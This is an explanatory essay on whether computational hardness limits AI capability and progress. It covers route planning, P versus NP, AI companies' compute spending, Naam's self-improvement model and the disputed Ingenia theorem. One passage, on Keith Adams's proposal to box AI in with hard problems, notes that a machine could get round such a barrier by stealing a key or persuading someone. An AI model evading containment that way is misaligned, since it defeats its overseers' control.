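# Computational cost as a limit on AI capability: exact solutions, good approximations and the speed of progress

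## What computation costs, and what it means for cost to be the limit

Every computation uses processor time, memory, electricity and money. In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the amount of computation that someone uses or has available, measured in arithmetic operations, processor time or money. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. Limits on computation are central to two disputes about AI. The first is about how capable any intelligence could become, given that some problems take an extremely large amount of computation to solve. The second is about how fast AI can improve when compute is scarce.

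### A delivery route

Suppose a van leaves a depot, calls at ten addresses and returns, and the dispatcher wants the shortest route. The most direct method is to measure every possible order of stops and keep the best. Any of the ten addresses can come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on, which makes 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or 3,628,800 orders. A computer that measures a billion orders a second finishes in four thousandths of a second. With 15 stops there are about 1.3 trillion orders, and the same computer needs 22 minutes. With 20 stops there are about 2.4 billion billion, and it needs 77 years. (A route has the same length driven backwards, so half the orders would do. That still leaves 39 years.)

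A simple rule avoids nearly all of this work by always sending the van to the nearest address it has not yet visited. For 20 stops the computer compares 20 distances, then 19, then 18, and so on, for 210 in all, and the route is ready at once. The route is usually decent, but sometimes it is bad, because the rule can skip an out-of-the-way address early on and then send the van across town for it at the end. Computer scientists call a method that usually gives good answers but does not guarantee them a heuristic. Its route is an approximation, an answer close enough to the best for the dispatcher to accept, whereas measuring every order gives an exact solution, which is certain to be the best.

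In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method that is much faster than measuring every order. It builds long routes out of short ones. For each group of stops, and each choice of which stop in the group comes last, it keeps only the shortest path. For 20 stops this takes roughly 400 million steps, less than half a second on the same computer. But each extra stop slightly more than doubles the work, so 40 stops take about 20 days and 60 stops about 130,000 years. Nobody has found a method whose work grows much more slowly on every possible map. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the best algorithms for this "travelling salesman" problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n stops.

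### How cost grows with size

An algorithm's running time is the number of steps it takes, written as a function of the size of its input, n. Merge sort, a standard way to put a list in order, takes about n log n steps. Comparing every item in a list with every other takes about n² steps. The table compares how quickly these running times and 2ⁿ grow, using a computer that does a billion steps a second.

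| Input size n | n log n | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86 steps | 400 steps | 1 million steps (0.001 seconds) |
| 50 | 282 steps | 2,500 steps | 1.1 million billion steps (13 days) |
| 100 | 664 steps | 10,000 steps | 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps (40 trillion years) |
| 1 million | 20 million steps (0.02 seconds) | 1 trillion steps (17 minutes) | a number of steps with 301,030 digits |

Faster hardware helps some methods much more than others. On a computer a thousand times as fast, a method that takes n² steps can handle an input about 30 times as large in the same time, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about ten more items.

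These formulas describe asymptotic running time, which is how the number of steps grows as the input grows without limit, ignoring constant factors. A constant factor is the multiplier in front of the formula, and it often decides which of two methods is faster in practice. A recent theorem about multiplying grids of numbers, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's work, is an example. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for grids n numbers wide, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found one that takes about n to the power 2.81. In the post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported that OpenAI had proved the best possible exponent to be exactly 9/4. For grids 10,000 numbers wide, that reduces a trillion steps to a billion, ignoring constant factors. But the schoolbook method is still faster at that size if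 the new method's constant factor is more than a thousand times larger, and the constant can't be worked out from the exponent.

The formula also depends on which inputs it covers. The worst case is the computation needed for the hardest input of a given size, while the average case is the computation typically needed over a stated distribution of inputs. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of Quicksort, a sorting method whose worst case grows as n². Merge sort has a better worst case, but Quicksort is usually faster. The gap between the worst and average cases can be far wider for harder problems. Exact methods have solved travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities, according to the same essay, which would be infeasible if every map were as hard as the worst one.

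### P, NP and a question that is still open

Some problems are slow to solve, but their solutions are quick to check. Basu and Sabin (2026) give Sudoku as an example in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Fortnow gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships, which is trivial, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

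P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a fast exact method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard. Deciding whether there is a route under 100 kilometres is in NP, because anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a route is the shortest.

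At the start of December 2026, 55 years after computer scientists first posed the question, it was still unknown whether P = NP. AI has settled several related questions. In October OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long one NP-hard problem must take to solve. In November both companies proved that VP and VNP differ, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations built from additions and multiplications. After that proof, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%, and wrote a day later that a proof "is not far". Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*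 (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt on a website where 117 AI agents had machine-checked 457 small results after about twenty hours, without bringing an answer visibly closer.

Whether P equals NP may matter less to AI than the question's fame suggests. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless even for ten items, while one that takes 2 to the power n/1000 steps is exponential but needs only about a thousand steps for ten thousand items. Fortnow allows that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, or that the two could differ while existing software works perfectly well on the problems people care about.

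### Impossible, unaffordable, or cheap if nearly right

People often call a problem "intractable" without saying which of several quite different difficulties they mean.

Some problems can't be solved with any amount of compute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

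Other problems have a method that would work but needs more computation than anyone can do. A 128-bit encryption key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A computer that tries a trillion keys a second would take about ten billion billion years to try them all. A particular cipher may have a shortcut, since nobody has proved otherwise, but an approximate answer wouldn't help, because a key with even one wrong bit doesn't decrypt the message.

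Approximation works much better in route planning. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that researchers had brought within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length by 2007. Closing the remaining gap would be worth almost nothing to a delivery company, though it could take more computation than all the work before it. So proving that a problem is NP-hard does not show that no machine can do it well. But good approximations can also be hard to compute. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, reported OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, guaranteeing even slightly better accuracy than standard methods do is NP-hard.

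### When compute is the binding constraint

A constraint is binding if loosening it a little would improve the result. To find out whether compute is binding, one can estimate how much one more unit of it would improve the result with everything else held fixed. The same test applies to data, time and better ideas.

The dispatcher may be limited by ideas, data or compute, depending on the circumstances. With 20 stops and a program that measures every order, the limit is ideas, because a computer twice as fast only cuts the wait from 77 years to 39, while Held and Karp's method cuts it to under half a second. Once the better program is running, a faster computer would save only a fraction of a second, and the dispatcher needs traffic data to shorten real journeys. With 36 stops and one night to plan, compute is the limit (leaving memory aside), since the program needs about 25 hours and a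 computer three times as fast would find the exact route by morning.

So compute can be necessary without being what limits the result. The dispatcher with 20 stops needs a computer but would gain nothing from a second one. People arguing about AI and compute often confuse needing compute with being limited by it. Evidence that AI could not have advanced without enormous computing power does not show what 10% more would achieve today.

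It was not obvious whether computational cost was the limit on OpenAI's GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. By then OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a mass of text. Scaling up post-training further would have taken more time as well as more compute, and Epoch AI thought market pressure had probably led OpenAI not to wait. If so, more chips alone would have helped less than more months to learn how to use them.

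### What AI companies use compute for

"Compute" in these debates covers three activities. Training compute is used to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference compute is used to run the finished model each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task. The rest goes to research experiments, which include small trial runs, tests of new methods, the generation of artificial training data, and whole models that a company never releases. Experiments often involve training too, so the useful distinction is between the final run that produces a released model and all the runs before it.

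Final training runs account for a minority of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. Those figures rest on press reports of documents for investors, and on a guess that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of released models at 9.6% of the $5 billion. The same calculation gave 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts in order to sell shares. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

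The pattern seems to have lasted, at least at Anthropic. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated share of less than a third on serving customers.

In a final training run, an extra chip allows a larger model or longer training. In inference, it lets a company serve more customers or have the model work longer on each answer. In research, it lets researchers test another idea. Companies can move many of their chips between these uses, so a shortage in one soon becomes a shortage in others. Still, anyone who claims that compute limits AI progress should specify which use is short of it.

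### The two disputes

People disagree about whether the hardness of problems limits what any intelligence can do. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that interesting problems grow harder much faster than they grow in size, so even a far more intelligent machine would get only a little further than people do. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues the opposite, that an agent rarely needs exact answers to worst-case problems and can get around the difficulty with approximations, specialised methods and more hardware. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) supports this view from within complexity theory. Fortnow wrote there that, apart from code-breaking, "we are running out of examples" of practical problems that would need P = NP.

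The dispute over speed is about whether limited compute bounds how fast AI can improve. The record so far is hard to interpret because compute and ideas have grown together. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some analysts expect progress to slow once chips, electricity or money can no longer keep up with this growth. Others expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. A third group accepts that AI can take over the research but holds that new ideas need testing, so even an unlimited supply of automated researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

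## The case that hard problems limit every intelligence

Ramez Naam argued in two 2014 blog posts that hard problems would keep any machine from quickly getting far ahead of humanity. "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" argues against the idea of a "singularity", in which a machine improves itself, uses its greater intelligence to improve itself again, and soon far surpasses people. "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", the second post, adds some mathematics.

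In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a published debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, Naam was fully convinced that people could in principle create smarter-than-human machines, either by designing an AI or by copying a human mind into a computer. Naam's objection was to how quickly such machines could improve themselves. Being twice as smart as a human, Naam said, doesn't mean that a machine can suddenly make itself infinitely smart.

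The main example in the first post is computational chemistry, the use of computers to calculate how molecules behave. Chemists began doing this in the 1950s, and the calculations are still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the computation required grows as N². In the second post, Naam adds the exact travelling salesman problem, the simulation of quantum systems and some cases of protein folding, and describes them all as exponentially difficult.

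Naam told Dvorsky that for NP-hard problems, exponentially more computing power gets you "something like linear progress". That is about right for exact methods whose work grows as 2ⁿ, such as Held and Karp's. Naam saw the same pattern in drug development, where progress has slowed exponentially even as computers have improved. People there call this slowdown "Eroom's Law", after Moore's Law (the steady doubling of computing power), with "Moore" spelled backwards.

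Naam argues from chemistry to AI by analogy. He thinks creating a mind is very likely a problem of the same kind, so a mind twice as capable would be more than twice as hard to create. Each round of self-improvement would then gain less than the one before.

### Working through the model

Paul Baumbart, a reader of the first post, turned this argument into a spreadsheet, and Naam published the resulting graph in the second post. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reproduces the graph with its caption, which contains enough detail to reconstruct the calculation. "Intelligence" here means the ability to do AI research, and the calculation starts from the assumption that a mind of level 1 can create a mind of level 2.

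Suppose that creating a mind of level I takes I^a units of work. If a is 2, a mind of level 2 is four times as hard to create as a mind of level 1. Since a mind of level 1 can create one of level 2, it must be able to do 2^a units of work in one generation. A mind of level I does I times as much research in the same time, or I × 2^a units. The next mind therefore has the level J for which J^a = I × 2^a, which gives

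J = 2 × I^(1/a)

The table starts from a mind of level 1 and applies this rule repeatedly.

| Difficulty (a) | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 | none |
| 1.1 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 108 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 7.72 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The ceiling is the level at which a mind can create only its own equal, and its value is 2^(a/(a−1)). This agrees with Naam's report that every model in the spreadsheet except the linear one converged. An exponential cost, e^I, gives a ceiling of about 3.15. Naam described the exponential curve as the lowest on the graph. It is below the quadratic curve, which has a ceiling of 4, but a cubic curve would have been lower.

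Naam concluded that "almost any non-linear difficulty" prevents a runaway. This is mathematically correct but much less reassuring than it sounds. When a is 1.1, self-improvement does converge, but on a mind 2,048 times as good at AI research as the first one. Whether self-improvement stalls or transforms the world depends on the value of a, and Naam's only basis for estimating it was an analogy with chemistry and route planning.

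The ceiling also depends on every generation having the same computers. Naam acknowledged that the graph left out new hardware arriving over time, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects to the argument mainly on this ground. Suppose that compute grows by a factor g each generation, and that twice the compute does twice the research (a large assumption in itself). After n generations the rule becomes

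J = 2 × (gⁿ × I)^(1/a)

and the ceiling is gone. With a = 2 and compute doubling each generation, the levels run 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, exactly as they did when the difficulty was linear and the hardware fixed. More generally, each generation ends up g^(1/(a−1)) times as capable as the last, so with a = 3 and the same doubling of compute the gain settles at 41% a generation. If the difficulty is exponential, each doubling of compute eventually adds about 0.69 of a level. That is Naam's "linear progress", and it never stops.

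Extra time has a similar effect, even on fixed hardware. With a = 2, a mind of level 4 can create one of level 8 if it works for four generations instead of one, and the mind of level 8 then needs eight generations to reach 16. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the level rises roughly in proportion to time. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the general version in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Growth that feeds on itself with diminishing returns is slower than exponential, and may be slower than linear, but it continues. So the model supports Naam against anyone who expects a machine to become vastly more capable overnight on the computers it starts with, but it doesn't support a permanent limit on how capable machines can become.

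Naam's first post also contains an often-quoted remark that does not fit the model. Naam wrote that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure is 1/√2, or 0.71. It would follow if a team of level 1 could create only a mind of level 1, because a mind of level 2 could then create one of level √2, or 1.41, which is 71% of 2. But the team in the example has already created a mind of level 2. From that starting point, which the second post uses, the AI of level 2 can create one of level 2.83, which is 141% of its own level. Naam had turned diminishing returns into negative returns. In any case, an AI could match itself by making a copy, as *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out.

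### Evidence from chess

In January 2018, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a version of the argument that starts from data on chess programs. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. Starting in the 1980s, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although hardware and algorithms were both improving exponentially.

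If designing better machines is like playing better chess, then intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. Its level at time T then grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The post called such diminishing returns "very plausible" for machine design, though it acknowledged that nobody can know for sure, and it put the burden of showing otherwise on those who believe in an intelligence explosion.

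Chess is better evidence than an analogy with chemistry, because performance depends entirely on the quality of thinking. But the straight line is partly a product of the Elo scale. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, 400 points means 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. A program that gains rating points steadily therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Elo and the odds of winning are both sensible measures of chess skill, but returns diminish only when measured in Elo. The slow, steady climb was also enough to take chess programs from losing against good amateurs to beating every human.

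### Walls around any machine

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, was less concerned with speed than with the work that will always be left for people. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he wrote that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. People who work at the edge of such problems therefore "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. Myhrvold saw intelligence as a huge collection of tasks that vary widely in complexity. Machines had mastered some that people find hard, such as chess and Go, but could not yet run over rough ground or read body language, and he expected the amount of work for people to keep growing.

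The theorems apply to people too. If no program can solve a problem efficiently, a mathematician can't either, unless human brains do something that no computer can do. So a proof that a problem is hard gives no reason to expect people to be better than machines at the part that remains unsolved. People can't count on staying ahead in mathematics either. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the separation of VP from VNP, which human specialists had worked on for years.

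Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, builds the argument on the premise that people and machines face the same limits. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) complains that the debate about superintelligence has no technical foundation. No definition of intelligence in mathematics or computer science lets anyone prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. Adams thinks "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can deal with as wide a range of problems as a person) rests on the same intuitions about what "smart" means, although it sounds more precise.

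Complexity theorists define a problem's hardness by the best method that could possibly exist for solving it, whoever or whatever finds that method, and their results don't depend on the details of the computer that runs it. Adams argues that hard problems therefore limit a machine however clever it is. Cryptographers already use hard problems as barriers, since an attacker without the key has to solve one to read the message, and Adams wants engineers to contain AI in the same way. Even if nobody does, Adams argues, hard problems are common enough in the world that AI systems will "find themselves boxed in", as people do. Adams admits having no worked-out method for turning cryptography into AI safety. The aim is to make people who want drastic measures, such as bans on whole branches of research, argue from something as rigorous as complexity theory.

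The complaint about intelligence is fair, and it applies to Naam as well as to the people Adams has in mind. Naam's model treats intelligence as a quantity by giving minds levels of 1, 2 and 2.83, and the caption's definition, the ability to do AI research, covers only one kind of intelligence.

The argument about boxes is weaker. Adams contrasts vague talk about intelligence with "settled theorems", but P ≠ NP, the proposition that makes these problems hard, is still a conjecture, as Adams acknowledges. A hard problem is also an obstacle only to a plan that involves solving it. A machine trying to read an encrypted message can steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. Most importantly, we can't infer from a shared limit how much those subject to it differ in ability. Humans and other apes face the same limits, but only humans built hydrogen bombs. To predict what a superhuman machine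 could do, Adams would need to show that humans are already close to those limits, and complexity theory has no theorem about that.

### The Ingenia theorem

Naam, Myhrvold and Adams all apply general facts about hard problems to AI by analogy. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues tried to prove a limit on AI directly. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so some program could in principle reproduce it, and they allow that this program might run quickly. But they claim that finding it by learning from examples is intractable, and that any AI built in the next few decades is therefore extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

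The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real one. Dr Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows, free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it. The examples come from a probability distribution, D. Both s and b are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of s.

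For each situation s, some set of behaviours B_s, out of the set B of all possible behaviours, counts as human-like. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find an algorithm A, with a program no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the share of all behaviours that are human-like in that situation, which is how often random guessing would succeed. So A has to beat guessing by a margin of ε(n). Dr Ingenia needs to find such an algorithm only with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

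This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 64 of them are human-like in each situation, so guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. If situations are described in n = 100 bits and an algorithm must beat guessing by 1/n², it needs to succeed only 6.26% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low on purpose, because if meeting it is intractable, then producing something that really behaves like a person must be too.

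The proof depends on a second problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example consists of a string x of n bits and a single-bit answer y, drawn from some distribution. Someone guarantees that one of two things is true:

1. There is an efficient program, no longer than k, that predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of that length, however slow, predicts y with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

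The task is to say which case holds. The margin in the second case is tiny, about one part in 10³⁰ if x has 10,000 bits and c is one half. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that telling perfect prediction from coin-flipping is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart. This rests on the standard assumption that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, solves every problem in NP. If so, no efficient method can always tell whether a short program that explains the data exists, let alone find it.

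Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would provide a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learner. She gives it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem as if they were human behaviour, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and K equal to k. Only two behaviours are now possible and one of them is right, so guessing succeeds half the time. She runs the learner, tests the algorithm it produces on fresh examples, repeats this many times, and keeps the algorithm that scores best.

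If a perfect program exists, the learner has probability δ(n) on each run of finding a program that clearly beats guessing, so repeated runs make success nearly certain. (If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance, 50,000 runs will all fail less than 1% of the time.) If no program beats guessing, the learner can't find one, however often it runs. The best score across the runs therefore distinguishes the two cases in polynomial time. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such learner can exist. The paper calls this the Ingenia theorem.

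Van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions. They argue that because real engineers use methods that finish in a reasonable time, the resulting systems can't have solved the problem and must be wrong "in exponentially many situations", however impressive they seem. They call such systems "decoys" and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They apply the result to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way of making the pieces and joining them would be a fast way of making the whole.

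### What the theorem is about

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the flaw within weeks. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a preprint that the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published in 2026, points out that the letter D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A learner that is good at learning human behaviour may be useless on examples from the second distribution. If so, it provides no way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is no contradiction.

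The appendix to the original paper requires a learner that works "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof is valid, but it proves only that no efficient method can learn every function from examples, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984. AI developers need only a method that can learn the kinds of things people learn.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human-like intelligence in the proof with image recognition in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition programs. Every step of the proof still holds, so learning to classify the photographs should be intractable. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that classified them well.

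The proof makes no use of the breadth of human thought, so it can't explain why a narrow task should be exempt and a broad one should not. Defenders of the theorem therefore can't rescue it by answering that ImageNet is a narrow task of fixed size, whereas the theorem is about how the computation required grows as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves apply the result to perception, which is close to recognising photographs.

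Learning is possible in practice because the data has structure. Natural images contain objects made of parts, and human chess moves follow the rules of chess, so most conceivable distributions are ruled out before learning starts. Engineers also choose methods whose built-in preferences, or inductive biases, suit the data. Convolutional networks, for instance, are particularly easy to train on natural images. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to account for both this structure and these inductive biases. It would also need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

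Guerzhoy considers whether some part of human behaviour could be as hard to learn as the arbitrary case. People can follow many different algorithms, and some of those have outputs that are very hard to predict. In an extreme example, nobody could learn to predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret, random, single-use key. This failure isn't interesting, because another human couldn't predict the messages either. Learning gets easier if the data include the steps that people write down along the way. And if people follow only algorithms that already exist as computer code, a learner could pick up the code. To repair the theorem this way, someone would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

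Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts objections to language models by the type of limit they invoke. Some critics hold that no computer could produce human-level language, others that it would take too much computation, and others that the models could represent the ability but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. A surprisingly large number of objections are about learning, and Guerzhoy treats the Ingenia theorem as the exemplary case because its assumptions are stated precisely enough for someone else to find the error. Guerzhoy has not proved the opposite and doesn't claim to. Human-level AI might still be unlearnable in practice and, as the original paper correctly notes, nobody has proved it inevitable.

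The original authors do not appear to have published a direct reply. Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the dangers of mixing the two fields. They criticise AI researchers for mistaking their artefacts for theories of the mind, or even for minds, and still cite the theorem as grounds for calling AI systems decoys. In a draft, they wrote that such systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. The journal's version has "cannot realistically" and adds the word "domain-general". The theorem doesn't establish this more cautious claim either.

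### The evidence from evolution

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks creating a human-level mind is intractable also has to explain why human beings exist. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable whenever P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck, and concludes that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

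That choice is not very attractive, since complexity theorists such as Aaronson and Fortnow believe that P ≠ NP. It is easier to give up the premise that producing a mind is intractable. Evolution did not require solving a worst-case problem, since any organism that survived and reproduced was good enough.

However, evolution's success doesn't directly contradict a claim about learning from data, because evolution had no samples of human behaviour to learn from. Its success also doesn't show that producing minds takes little computation. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms, and a process can avoid exponential growth in computation and still need far more than any company can afford.

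The other way out is to accept that evolution was lucky. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had already explored this. It treats the design of a mind as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the cost of the search grows exponentially with the length of the program. Evolution's chance of success on any one planet would then be tiny, but in an infinite universe it would succeed somewhere. Any observers would find that it had succeeded on their own planet, however unlikely that was, because they could not exist anywhere else. Explanations that rely on this kind of selection are called anthropic.

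The idea can be compared with the fossil record. If life has to get through several very unlikely steps before a planet becomes uninhabitable, those steps should be spread roughly evenly over the time available. Earth has about a billion years left before it loses its oceans. Yet the obvious place for the unlikely step is between our common ancestors with chimpanzees and modern humans, which is very recent and soon after much other progress. To explain this, the essay divides intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection can readily improve, and a hard one, which appeared once, by luck, in an ape-like ancestor. Selection then quickly adapted the easy module to work with the hard one. On this account, engineers could reach human-level AI only by copying the hard module from the brain, and could exceed that level only by improving the easy one.

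In the comments, one reader noted that the computation required could grow exponentially in general and still be manageable at the human level, which the author accepted. Another said that complexity theory is a bad guide to reaching a fixed level of intelligence, as opposed to ever higher ones. A third pointed out that chimpanzees already show self-awareness, problem-solving and some grasp of other minds, so the lucky step, if there was one, would have come earlier. The author later called the essay's treatment of anthropics "unforgivably oversimplified".

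The explanation is hard to refute, because a lucky planet and an ordinary one look much the same to the people living on them. Language models gained broad abilities from ordinary training, without any astronomical luck, but this may be only weak evidence against the explanation. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they may have copied much of what evolution found instead of finding it again.

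## The case that good approximations are enough

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is a direct reply to Naam and Myhrvold. Neither had spelled out every step from hard problems to the conclusion that AI won't change much, so Gwern filled in the gaps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult complexity classes, such as NP.
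2. An agent can solve tasks in NP or harder classes only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
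8. So AI as a whole will make little difference.

Gwern thinks the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, but that each of the first five premises is questionable or false. However, the conclusion doesn't follow if only most tasks are hard, because an AI could still change the world through the rest. The second premise is also false as worded, since NP includes easy problems like searching a list, so it has to mean NP-hard tasks. The conclusion also goes beyond Naam's, which was only about speed, so someone can reject this argument and still agree with Naam.

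### Ways around a hard problem

Gwern focuses mostly on the first premise. A proof that a problem is NP-hard applies to methods that find the exact answer for every possible input. An agent that doesn't need an exact answer every time can avoid this difficulty in several ways.

A computer can use a method that relies on chance. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number is prime by picking smaller numbers at random and using each to look for evidence that it is not. If the large number is not prime, a single pick misses the evidence at most a quarter of the time, and twenty picks all miss it less than once in a trillion tries. After enough picks, an error is more likely to come from a hardware fault than from bad luck.

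Randomness probably can't do much against NP-hard problems. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) describes a standard conjecture that any problem a randomised method can solve in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time without randomness. In an exchange reprinted in *Can noise have power?*, Aaronson says that randomness never helps with the average case, because a randomised method is a mixture of fixed methods, and at least one of those must do as well as the mixture does on average. Randomness is useful mainly against the worst case. For example, someone who knows how Quicksort divides its lists can give it lists that take n² steps, but not if it divides them at random.

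An agent can also rely on its problems being typical ones. The satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, is to find out whether any setting of a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Programmers translate planning problems into such formulas, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a planner that Jussi Rintanen described in 2012. It solved a satellite problem with 19.89 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The number of possible settings has about six million digits. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls a cartoon from a famous 1979 textbook in which an employee tells the boss that nobody else can find a fast method either. A proof that a problem was this hard was then a reason to give up, but Fortnow now treats it as "a starting point to try other approaches".

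Which problems are typical depends on where they come from. Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, writes that there is "a large gap" between a problem not being easy and its being difficult, since a method could fail in the worst case and still solve most instances. In the 1980s some computer scientists suspected that all problems that are hard in the worst case were easy on average. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) traces this belief to a result showing that a standard method quickly solved nearly all random formulas generated in one particular way. Two groups then generated random problems differently and found many hard ones.

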